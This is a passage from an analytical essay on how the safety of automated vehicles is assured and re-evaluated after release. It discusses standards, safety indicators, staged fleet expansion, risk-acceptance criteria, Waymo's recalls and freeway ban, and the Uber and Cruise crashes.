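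Waymo's low injury rate is evidence that Waymo's methods work, but even a much longer record would not automatically support the ISO standards. To credit the standards, we would need to know which of their requirements Waymo follows and how its injury rate compares with those of companies that ignore them. No such comparison is possible while only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. BMW built its level 3 system around ISO 26262 but has published no injury figures for it.

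There is even less experience with end-to-end learning. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at a company that develops end-to-end systems, think it is difficult to justify the safety of these systems by standards alone, because nobody has validated standards for such a new technology. ISO 21448 lets developers shorten their test driving if they have expert knowledge of similar systems. However, Betschinske and colleagues know of no standardised way to quantify such knowledge, and they warn that even a small change to software can significantly alter its behaviour.

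Conformity is therefore reasonable evidence of low risk for a brake controller, but weak evidence for a driving system that relies on machine learning. ISO 21448 makes a similar distinction by excluding airbags and stability control from its scope, because engineers already have well-trusted ways to validate them.

### What conformity is good for

A standard can prevent harm even if nobody can calculate how much. It records mistakes that engineers have made before, so that new teams can avoid repeating them. For example, a team might move a camera by a few centimetres without retesting the network, or use a faulty labelling program that marks children as adults in the training data. ISO 26262 requires teams to manage changes and check software tools, and BMW examined its own training tools for errors in accordance with ISO/PAS 8800. Werling and colleagues add that many software faults come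 from poor specifications rather than coding mistakes. If so, writing and reviewing requirements is tedious but worth doing for a neural network too.

Standards also set a minimum for the work done on a vehicle, though not for the vehicle's safety. An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose that half of all designs are safe enough, and that 90 per cent of the safe designs conform to a standard, compared with 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. Learning that a design conforms raises the probability that it is safe from 50 to 60 per cent, while learning that it does not conform lowers it to 20 per cent. With these figures, a regulator would learn more from a missing declaration of conformity than from a valid one, and would have good reason to ask for conformity without treating it as sufficient.

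Finally, the records that conformity requires make neglect easier to prove. After a crash in low sun, investigators can ask for the analysis of conditions that impair the camera. If the company declared conformity with ISO 21448 but never did this analysis, investigators can show neglect without having to estimate the risk of the whole vehicle. If the analysis exists but dismisses low sun as harmless, they can see who made that decision and on what evidence. The records can also protect a company that did all the prescribed work but still released a dangerous car, because the company can use them to show that the standard did not require it to find the hazard.

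## How is residual risk re-evaluated after release?

Carmakers have traditionally done most of their safety work before a model goes on sale. According to Koopman and Widen, the industry presumes that a vehicle is safe once series production begins and handles defects found later through recalls. This approach suits a brake controller better than a driverless car, because developers release driverless cars knowing that their list of hazards is incomplete. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that these developers cannot wait for a clear trend in crashes before acting and must also respond to near misses.

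Re-evaluation can happen within seconds in the car, over weeks as fleet data arrive, or over months and years as the company decides how many more cars to put on the road.

### From an assumption to an alarm

Suppose that the developers of a robotaxi assume it will hardly ever drive into a closed construction zone. After release, they can keep testing that assumption in a loop (the figures are invented):

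1. They write the assumption into the safety case as a claim: the car enters a closed construction zone at most once per million miles.
2. They attach a safety performance indicator to the claim, which is a measured quantity with a threshold. Here it is the number of incursions in 10 million miles, and the threshold is 16.
3. The company collects reports of incursions from the cars, remote staff and the public, and counts them.
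4. If the count reaches 16, engineers look for the cause. Perhaps a city has started to use a new type of barrier.
5. Meanwhile, the company restricts the service. The options that Ratiu and colleagues list range from lower speeds and closed-off areas to grounding the whole fleet.
6. The engineers correct the software, the safety case or both.
7. The company reviews the corrected version as it reviewed the original, releases it and starts a new count.

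Engineers call a safety case that they maintain in this way a dynamic safety case.

The limit in the claim has to follow from the risk the company has accepted. If one incursion in 1,000 seriously injures someone, a limit of one incursion per million miles allows one serious injury per billion miles.

Incursions are a leading indicator because most harm nobody and they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Crashes are a lagging indicator, and according to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. They also note that a claim can be false even when its indicator stays below the threshold. For example, the car may enter construction zones that nobody reports.

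A breach may require a new threshold rather than a change to the vehicle. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* gives the example of an automated lorry that must not drive in heavy snow, with an indicator that tracks how often it fails to detect such snow. After a breach, the developers may conclude that they based the threshold on a wrong assumption, and recalibrate it. Or they may find that the lorry does keep driving in weather it cannot handle, in which case they have to change its sensors or its ODD and rewrite the part of the safety case that relied on them.

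Recalibration is much cheaper, so a company under pressure will be tempted to choose it. If it raises a threshold without showing what was wrong with the old calculation, it has accepted more risk.

### How long a doubled rate stays hidden

Suppose that an update makes the robotaxi enter construction zones twice as often. If incursions are independent of one another, the chance of 16 or more in a window where m are expected is

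1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m¹⁵/15!)

At the old rate, m is 10 and the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. If the rate doubles, m is 20 and the chance of reaching the threshold is 84 per cent, so the company will probably detect the change within 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet covered that distance in two and a half weeks in mid-2026. If the rate rose tenfold, the count would typically reach the threshold after 1.6 million miles, or less than three days at that fleet's pace.

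The same test takes much longer for rarer events. The table gives the distance in which ten events would normally happen, and how long a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need to cover it. The first two rates are invented, and the others come from Waymo's driverless record up to June 2026.

| Event | Normal rate | Distance for the test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking for no reason | once in 10,000 miles | 100,000 miles | 4 hours |
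| Entering a closed construction zone | once in 1 million | 10 million | 2.5 weeks |
| Crash with any reported injury | once in 1.5 million | 15 million | 4 weeks |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | once in 90 million | 900 million | 4.3 years |
| Fatal crash | once in 136 million | 1.4 billion | 6.5 years |

A larger fleet would reach the threshold sooner, but this test would still raise the alarm only after the sixteenth fatal crash. A company that updates its software every six weeks would also have released more than 50 versions in those six and a half years, so it could hardly determine from the alarm which update was responsible.

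For rare and severe harm, a company has to rely on leading indicators, which help only if they are linked to the harm. More hard braking may well precede more rear-end collisions. But a fault that makes the car accelerate towards a pedestrian once in 100 million miles might not affect any everyday measurement.

With a lower threshold, a company could detect problems earlier but would get more false alarms. Even with a threshold of 16, the construction-zone indicator would produce about one false alarm a year, and 100 such indicators would produce about 100. Raising the threshold to 20 would cut the total for all 100 indicators to about seven a year, but if the rate doubled, the chance of a breach within one window would be only 53 per cent.

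The investigation also takes time. At the doubled rate, the fleet enters about eight construction zones a week instead of four. If the engineers need a month to find the cause and the company does not restrict the service in the meantime, the fleet will make about 17 more incursions than it would have at the old rate.

### What a car can estimate while driving

A fleet's average risk can be very different from the risk at a particular moment. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to calculate the risk at each moment on board the vehicle. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which shows threats on the left, a dangerous event in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers in between.

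In their example, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that normally slows the car down. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, which is the event in the middle, and the second barrier is emergency braking based on radar. The collision rate is then

rate of obstacles × chance that the network fails × chance that emergency braking fails

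In an example with invented figures, a car encounters ten obstacles an hour. In good conditions, the network fails to slow the car for one obstacle in 10,000, and emergency braking then fails one time in 100, which gives one collision in 100,000 hours. If dirt covers a camera in heavy rain, the network might fail one time in 100 and emergency braking one time in ten, which would raise the rate a thousandfold, to one collision in 100 hours.

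The car selects the probabilities that fit its current state. Monitors check whether the cameras are blurred or covered and whether the images differ from those in the network's training data. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the car can stop.

Hartsell and colleagues tested the method in about 600 simulated drives. Drives with a higher estimated risk had more collisions, and the changing estimates fitted the results better than a constant rate, even one calculated afterwards from the same drives. The estimates were too high in the most dangerous conditions. The simulated car had a collision every 72 seconds on average, so the researchers had plenty of collisions to compare with their estimates. For a car that crashes once in 40,000 hours, they would need years of driving in the same conditions to check a single estimate.

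The method also multiplies the failure probabilities of the barriers, so it assumes that they fail independently, as was assumed for BMW's three sensors. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors lengthened each processing cycle from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds on the researchers' computer. At 60 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres per cycle instead of 0.4.

A car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of the miss, so it cannot count its own misses. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) suggests measuring proxies instead. Several networks can examine the same image, and disagreement between them is a reason for the car to slow down. The weather, the time of day and the car's speed are also useful because they affect how well it can perceive its surroundings. Comparing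 networks gives no warning, however, if they all confidently make the same mistake.

To estimate the risk in conditions such as fog, developers need to know how often a component fails in them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of situation and updating it with data from the field. For example, rain or no rain, strong or light wind, and day or night combine to give eight situations. If the car detects rain with 80 per cent confidence, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the record for rain and 0.2 in the record for dry weather.

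The first test used 5,000 simulated observations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the correct rates in all eight situations. The second test used an object detector on 10,000 photographs of real traffic, grouped by weather and time of day. The estimates for people follow the rule used earlier for the pedestrian sensor.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
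|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure looks precise because it comes from almost 25,000 people, but it doesn't show the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues combined the separate records into one estimate and got the same 65 per cent, but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because their estimate accounts for how little data some situations have.

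They treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data or keep the system out of such conditions, but it is stronger evidence than that suggests. If the 22 detections were independent, the true share in fog would be between about 8 and 45 per cent, well below the share in clear weather. They may not be independent, though, because one photograph can show several people.

These figures don't measure the risk of a moving car. The test covered one component and counted a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the vehicle. A real car also captures each person in many successive images, usually with several sensors. Engineers would still need a calculation like BMW's to estimate injuries from the detector's misses.

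Each situation also has fewer observations as the number of conditions grows. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce about a million situations, most of which a fleet would rarely encounter. And the method gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so after an update, a long record from the previous software could hide a new weakness.

### Expanding in stages

A company may be able to show that its cars will probably be safe for the next month even if it cannot show that they will be safe for the next ten years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* suggested this approach for aircraft in 2014. When an airliner enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in that time, that record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

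Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast a fleet of automated vehicles may grow in this way. The assessor begins with a probability, P, that the vehicle has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, it has a mishap with probability q per kilometre. After a certain distance without a mishap, the probability of a further distance without one is

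[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

The assessor does not know q, so the method uses whichever value makes the result lowest, as in conservative Bayesian inference.

Suppose that P is 80 per cent and a single test car has driven 10,000 kilometres in a month without a mishap. The company wants to know whether it can drive 30,000 kilometres next month. In the worst case, a faulty car would have a mishap about once every 20,000 kilometres. At that rate, it would have a 61 per cent chance of getting through the first month without a mishap, but would probably have one in the second.

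- After the clean month, the probability that the car is faulty falls from 20 to 13 per cent.
- A faulty car would have a 78 per cent chance of a mishap in the next 30,000 kilometres.
- The risk of a mishap in that distance is therefore at most 0.13 × 0.78, or about 10 per cent.

The company can thus be 90 per cent confident of having no mishap over a further three times the distance it has already driven. Bishop and colleagues call this further distance the confidence horizon. In their example, the company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, for a total of 13 car-months. If there has still been no mishap, this experience supports another 39 car-months, which nine cars would use up in just over four months.

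The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, so the fleet covers four times the distance in twice the time. After a year without a mishap, the company would have 90 per cent confidence in one more year, rather than the three it would have with a fleet of fixed size. A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. In another of the paper's examples, quadrupling production after five years cuts it from 7.2 years to 4.5.

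These bounds on the risk over a limited distance are much easier to justify than a bound on the death rate over a vehicle's lifetime, but they still depend on P. However long the fleet drives, the method never puts the total risk of a mishap from a fault above the initial 20 per cent, because it starts with an 80 per cent probability that the car has no such fault. With staged expansion, a serious fault will probably show up while only a few cars have it, although a faulty car is no safer.

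Nobody expects a car on public roads to be free of dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues also allow P to be the confidence that accidents are very rare, at no more than one in 100 million kilometres. Such a car has at most a 1 per cent chance of an accident over its first million kilometres, so treating it as perfect makes little difference. The approximation fails over much longer distances. In the simple version of the method, a single accident also reduces P to zero. That would be a reasonable warning in the first few months, but a large fleet will eventually have an accident even if its cars are acceptably safe.

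The calculation further assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Bishop and colleagues think this realistic for machines in mines and factories, but not for road vehicles at the current pace of development. Each update weakens the old evidence, and they warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate go up and down without lowering it in the long run. (UL 4600 requires developers to record which version each measurement belongs to, so at least they can separate the data.)

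Moving to a new area weakens the old evidence in a similar way, even if the new area seems easier. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new area is no worse for the vehicle than the old one. With 200 successful scenarios from the new area alone, the guaranteed confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 successful scenarios from the old area raises it only to 89.9 per cent, and more would add almost nothing.

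### Waymo's school buses and freeways

Several of Waymo's recent problems went through the whole re-evaluation loop, some more than once. In autumn 2025, its cars were driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted 19 illegal passes between August and late November. A video from Atlanta had already led the federal regulator to open an investigation in October.

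Waymo updated its software in November and filed a formal recall in December, about four months after the school year began. The district still recorded at least five of the 19 passes after Waymo told it that an update had addressed the problem. According to the *Wired* report that Koopman cites, the district also tried unsuccessfully to help with the retraining.

These passes were the kind of leading indicator that a dynamic safety case needs, because they occurred often enough to count and revealed a danger to children that Waymo's injury statistics could not have shown. But much of the evidence came from cameras that Waymo did not own. A car that does not recognise a bus's stop signal may not record the violation, so an indicator based only on the car's own perception could have stayed at zero.

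After Waymo had incidents in construction zones on 18 May 2026, it took corrective steps and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted its operations. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV concluded that the pattern had persisted despite both measures. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*). A video of a Waymo attempting this kind of pass spread widely online (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

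On 11 November, almost six months after the incidents in May, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after*). Potter notes that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California.

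While the pause lasts, driverless cars pose no risk on freeways, whether or not anyone understands the fault. The effect on total risk is less clear, because some passengers will take longer trips on city streets instead and others will drive themselves.

Showing that a correction has worked is harder. Suppose a car enters one in 500 of the closures it encounters, and an update makes no difference. The fleet would still have a 55 per cent chance of passing the next 300 closures without entering one, and its engineers might believe they had solved the problem. As with the pedestrian sensor, they would need about 3,000 encounters without an incursion to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

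Waymo cannot currently collect that evidence with driverless cars in California. According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said the order covers testing as well as operation. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Until then, evidence from simulation or a closed track could help, but Waymo would have to show that the simulated or staged closures are as varied as real ones.

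By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A recall without a fix informs the regulator and the public of a hazard, but it reduces the risk only if the company also keeps its cars out of situations where the hazard occurs.

Errors around school buses and construction closures were relatively easy to catch with this kind of monitoring because they were visible from outside the car, they happened repeatedly, and bus cameras or other witnesses recorded some of them. Few outsiders would notice a car that regularly passes cyclists slightly too closely, or one that detects people in wheelchairs later than other pedestrians. If the company has no indicator for such behaviour either, it may go unnoticed until someone is injured.

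Reports from outsiders can also help a company estimate how much its own indicators miss. If Waymo's logs had flagged only five of the 19 passes in Austin, for example, its engineers could have estimated that the logs were missing about three-quarters of such passes. Ratiu and colleagues propose a similar check for the whole set of indicators: counting the losses that occurred without warning from any of them. A high count would mean that the company is measuring the wrong things, but it cannot start counting until a loss has happened.

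## Can a process be enough without a fixed level of safety?

A company that monitors its cars and corrects the faults it finds can show that they are getting safer, but not that they were safe enough to carry passengers when it launched them. Suppose that a new robotaxi injures people eight times as often as human drivers do, and that its developers halve the rate every year. It will match human drivers after three years. If the fleet drives ten million miles a year, it will by then have had about 415 more injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, by Waymo's benchmark, despite improving every year. To decide whether to delay the launch, the developers need to know what level of safety is enough.

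A process also needs a level of danger at which cars are taken off the road, because a car can be improving and still be too dangerous to drive. Some danger may not come from a correctable fault. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a fleet that drives as well as the average 18-year-old. Engineers might find no defect in it, but the streets would become more dangerous if it replaced a city's experienced drivers.

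Engineers disagree more about which level of safety to require than about whether to require one. Those who describe safety as a repeated process usually include a level. In the process that Salem and colleagues propose, developers start another round of risk reduction if the residual risk violates an acceptance criterion. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, applies a similar rule to the search for dangerous scenarios and adds that better risk estimates would help developers decide when to stop searching.

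### Four ways to set the level

Positive risk balance, from which BMW derived its risk budget, requires automated vehicles to cause less harm than human drivers would in comparable driving. In 2017, a German ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars. Comparable driving is hard to define because risk varies by road. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest.

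They also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose that over the same distance average cars have 100 crashes, new cars with automatic emergency braking and a human driver have 70, and the same new cars driven by software have 90. The software-driven cars have 10 per cent fewer crashes than average cars but 29 per cent more than the same cars with a human driver, so the improvement over average cars comes entirely from the brakes.

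"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the main criterion in British safety law, concerns the measures a company could still take. It must take a measure unless

cost of the measure > k × deaths prevented × value of preventing a death

where k is greater than 1, because the cost has to be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For example, an extra sensor might cost £1 million for a whole fleet and prevent 0.2 deaths over the fleet's life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. The company has to fit the sensor if k is 3, but not if k is 2.

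ALARP suits a process well, since a sensor that is too expensive this year may be affordable at the next review. By itself, though, it would allow a very dangerous car that nobody knows how to improve at a reasonable price. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore also sets a maximum risk of death, which is 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public.

Under the French criterion "globally at least as good" (GAMAB), a new system must be at least as safe as the one that already exists. If a robotaxi replaces bus trips, the existing system could be the bus, which is much safer per passenger than a car. A company might also compare each software release with the previous one, but small increases in risk can add up unless it uses a fixed benchmark. If its tests cannot detect a 5 per cent increase in risk, ten such increases in a row would make the car 63 per cent more dangerous, even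 though every release had passed.

Minimum endogenous mortality, which Werling and colleagues used to interpret the targets in ISO 26262, limits the risk that a technology adds to one person's life to about 1 in 100,000 per year. This is much stricter than a comparison with human drivers. In 2016 more than 37,000 people died on American roads, out of a population of about 323 million. Existing traffic would therefore exceed the limit, with a risk of about 11 in 100,000. The table shows what each criterion would permit if automated cars did all the driving in the United States.

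| Criterion | Deaths per year it would permit |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | fewer than 37,000 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | no fixed number |
| At least as good as the existing system | up to 37,000, or far fewer if the comparison is with buses |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | about 3,200 |

Public opinion may be closer to the strict end. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a vehicle four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require a vehicle about a hundred times as safe.

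### A better average with more dead pedestrians

All the totals in the table have the same weakness. In an invented city, automated cars replace every human driver:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 80 | 24 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 64 |

The automated cars kill 36 per cent fewer people overall, so they easily achieve a positive risk balance. But they kill twice as many pedestrians, and the benefit goes to the people riding in the cars.

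Koopman and Widen would reject these cars. They want a vehicle to satisfy several constraints at once, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another:

- It has a positive risk balance, measured against similar cars in similar conditions.
- It does not transfer risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- It hardly ever drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, and it avoids crashes that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause.
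- Its makers follow the industry's safety standards.
- No particular behaviour poses an unreasonable risk.
- Its makers deal with ethical concerns such as transparency and accountability.

Part of their argument comes from law. A court that tries a driver for running a red light and killing someone does not subtract the lives the driver has saved elsewhere. They also want companies to count every crash, including those where someone else was to blame, because a robotaxi that brakes oddly could be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault.

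Koopman has since connected this approach with "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that meets every requirement instead of maximising one number. But each requirement still needs a threshold. Koopman and Widen, for example, ask for "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving, which could mean running one red light in a million or one in a billion.

More constraints also require more evidence. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death rises to 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. If an assessor checks 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent level, a car that is exactly as safe as human drivers for every group has a 64 per cent chance of appearing worse for at least one. In practice, assessors have to rely on events that are more frequent than deaths. Waymo's injury record shows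 93 per cent fewer crashes involving pedestrians and no sign of the shift in the example.

Koopman and Widen often defend their constraints by predicting that the public will not accept a car that violates them, but that prediction could be wrong. Fairness is a better reason, because the pedestrians in the example bear an extra risk for a service that other people use. Still, 36 more people die in the city each year that these cars are kept off the road. The constraint therefore leads to 36 more deaths if the developers can solve the pedestrian problem with one year of further testing, and 360 if they need ten years.

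### The case for early release

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to calculate the price of waiting. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares releasing automated cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The underlying model adds up deaths year by year with and without automated cars, and its users choose how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve and how much more people travel. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios:

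- Cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020 and become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They do 80 per cent of all driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
- Cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They do 80 per cent of all driving after 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

In none of the scenarios did waiting save more lives in the long run. It could do about as well if cars improved quickly without wide deployment, but Kalra and Groves considered that implausible, because they expected cars to learn mainly from driving. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.)

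A much simpler model can test how far the result depends on learning. Suppose that human drivers would kill 40,000 people every year, and that adoption and safety both improve in a straight line:

lives saved in a year = 40,000 × automated share of driving × reduction in the death rate

| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 430,000 |
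| Cars reach 90% by 2035 in testing alone, release then | 580,000 |
| The same, but adoption catches up at once with the early release | 780,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 96,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, which include growth in travel, but early release again saves almost twice as many lives as waiting until 2040. Only about a third of its advantage depends on the assumption that cars need public deployment to improve. About half arises because people replace their cars slowly, which makes any delay in starting more harmful. This is a good reason to release private cars early, but a weaker one for robotaxis, since a company with a proven design can expand its fleet much faster than a country's drivers replace their cars.

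Waymo's record fits poorly with the idea that cars become safe mainly through wide deployment. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an early comparison found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. After 271.3 million miles the figure was 82 per cent. Waymo therefore seems to have achieved most of its advantage while its driverless fleet was small, although it had already done years of testing with safety drivers. It may still have learned a lot since then, because it has held the rate steady while moving into more difficult cities.

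Data from several companies do not settle the matter either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no statistically significant fall in incidents per million miles between 2020 and 2024. The estimated trend was a fall of 0.023 per month, or about 1.4 over five years. That is large compared with the average rate of 1.67, so the data may be too sparse to confirm it. The incident and mileage data are also poorly matched, since the incidents come from several states and the miles only from California.

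Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves's model also treats a car's safety at release as known, an assumption that matters more for the process view. Suppose a company believes its car is 10 per cent safer than human drivers when it is really 50 per cent more dangerous. If the car still improves to 90 per cent safer by 2035, the simple model gives about 1,900 extra deaths in the first five years, and the lives saved later far outnumber them. If the car does not improve and nobody withdraws it, there are 5,000 extra deaths after five years and 20,000 after ten. Early release is therefore a reasonable gamble only if someone will detect a bad car and withdraw it.

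More travel could also cancel out a small safety advantage. If cars that are 10 per cent safer lead people to drive 20 per cent more, deaths rise by 8 per cent. Kalra herself thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry.

### Two crashes

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dual carriageway at night. According to Burton and colleagues' summary of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings, the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its prediction of her path each time the classification changed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was unavoidable. Uber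 had programmed it not to brake in such cases, to avoid needless braking after false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to react, but the driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the tests.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, and Arizona for weak oversight of testing. Burton and colleagues trace the crash through three layers. The state wanted to attract business and lacked expertise. The company was under market pressure and handed responsibility to a badly supervised employee. The engineers underestimated how pedestrians and a bored safety driver would behave. A better classifier would have corrected only some of these problems.

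Uber was repeatedly testing and correcting its software, so errors were expected, but it lacked a condition for being on the road while the software was immature. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. If an attentive driver misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the car hits someone once in a million hours, but if an inattentive driver misses half, it hits someone once in 2,000 hours. A rule to stop testing whenever drivers' measured attention fell below a set level would therefore have been useful, even though nobody knew the software's true failure rate.

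Koopman and Widen describe the safety driver as a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. The driver received probation after a plea deal, and prosecutors did not charge the company. The industry revised its standard for test driving after the crash, but by early 2024 Koopman and Widen knew of no operating company that had publicly said it followed the standard.

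The second crash involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and then, according to The Autopian, began pulling over to clear the traffic lane. This is usually sensible after a crash, but she was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman and Widen's rule that every crash counts matters here because a record limited to crashes that the robotaxi started would omit this one, including the dragging.

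Cruise's conduct afterwards did as much damage to the company as the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise's reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission and admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors gave up on robotaxis that December.

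Kalra had feared a backlash against a fairly safe car. At Cruise, concealment made the backlash much worse, and no threshold could have prevented that, because a regulator cannot apply a limit to events it does not know about. A process needs complete reports to someone outside the company with the power to stop the cars. It also needs limits on both testing and release, as Uber's case shows.

### Who may accept the risk?

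Unlike passengers, pedestrians cannot opt out of the risk from robotaxis. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander ask whether everyone affected has agreed to the way automated cars redistribute risk. They cite a study from Singapore in which the people most likely to benefit, such as city dwellers with high incomes, were also more willing to accept the risk. A survey of likely customers would therefore overstate how willing everyone else is to accept it.

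Even passengers have trouble giving informed consent, because it requires an accurate idea of the risk. Waymo's record on fatal crashes is still consistent with a rate anywhere from a small fraction of the human rate to slightly above it, and a new company would have far less to tell its passengers.

Menon and Alexander acknowledge that nobody explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either. This makes it hard to justify giving every pedestrian a veto over automated cars, which would let any one of them block even a change that made all pedestrians safer. But the same fact does not give a developer the right to decide for pedestrians. The developer profits from an early release, while other people bear some of the risk.

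According to CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025), Jonathan Slotkin, writing in *The New York Times*, compared Waymo's results to a clinical trial that researchers end early because the treatment clearly works. The comparison is helpful, but it also supports stricter rules than road testing has had, because patients in a trial normally consent and researchers decide beforehand which results would make them stop, whether for harm or benefit.

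The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit later. Suppose releasing an immature car causes ten extra deaths this year and has a 30 per cent chance of preventing 100 deaths in 20 years' time. The expected benefit is 30 lives. If an economist discounts future lives by 3 per cent a year, the benefit falls to about 17, and at 6 per cent it falls to nine, fewer than the ten lost now. Koopman and Widen call this transfer from present to future road users ethically controversial. Nobody can determine from crash data which discount rate is right, or whether to discount at all, so the choice belongs with an authority that answers to both groups. Such an authority could more easily justify a release that raises nobody's risk than one that raises some people's risk to save more lives overall.

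### A level for every stage

Blumenthal's RAND presentation, *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, treats processes, measurements and thresholds as complementary. In her staircase analogy, a developer uses evidence from processes and measurements to reach one threshold, then starts towards the next. This can work even if nobody can bound the death rate at the start, because the early thresholds can concern harm that is more frequent than deaths.

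Suppose that an authority allows a small fleet to drive 2.5 million miles, over which human drivers would have about nine injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark. It decides in advance that the fleet may expand after four or fewer, must stay the same size after five to 15, and must leave the road as soon as it has 16. If crashes are independent, the outcomes are as follows:

| The car's true injury-crash rate | Expand | Stay the same size | Leave the road |
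|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's rate up to June 2026 | 97% | 3% | almost never |
| The human rate | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| Three times the human rate | almost never | under 1% | over 99% |

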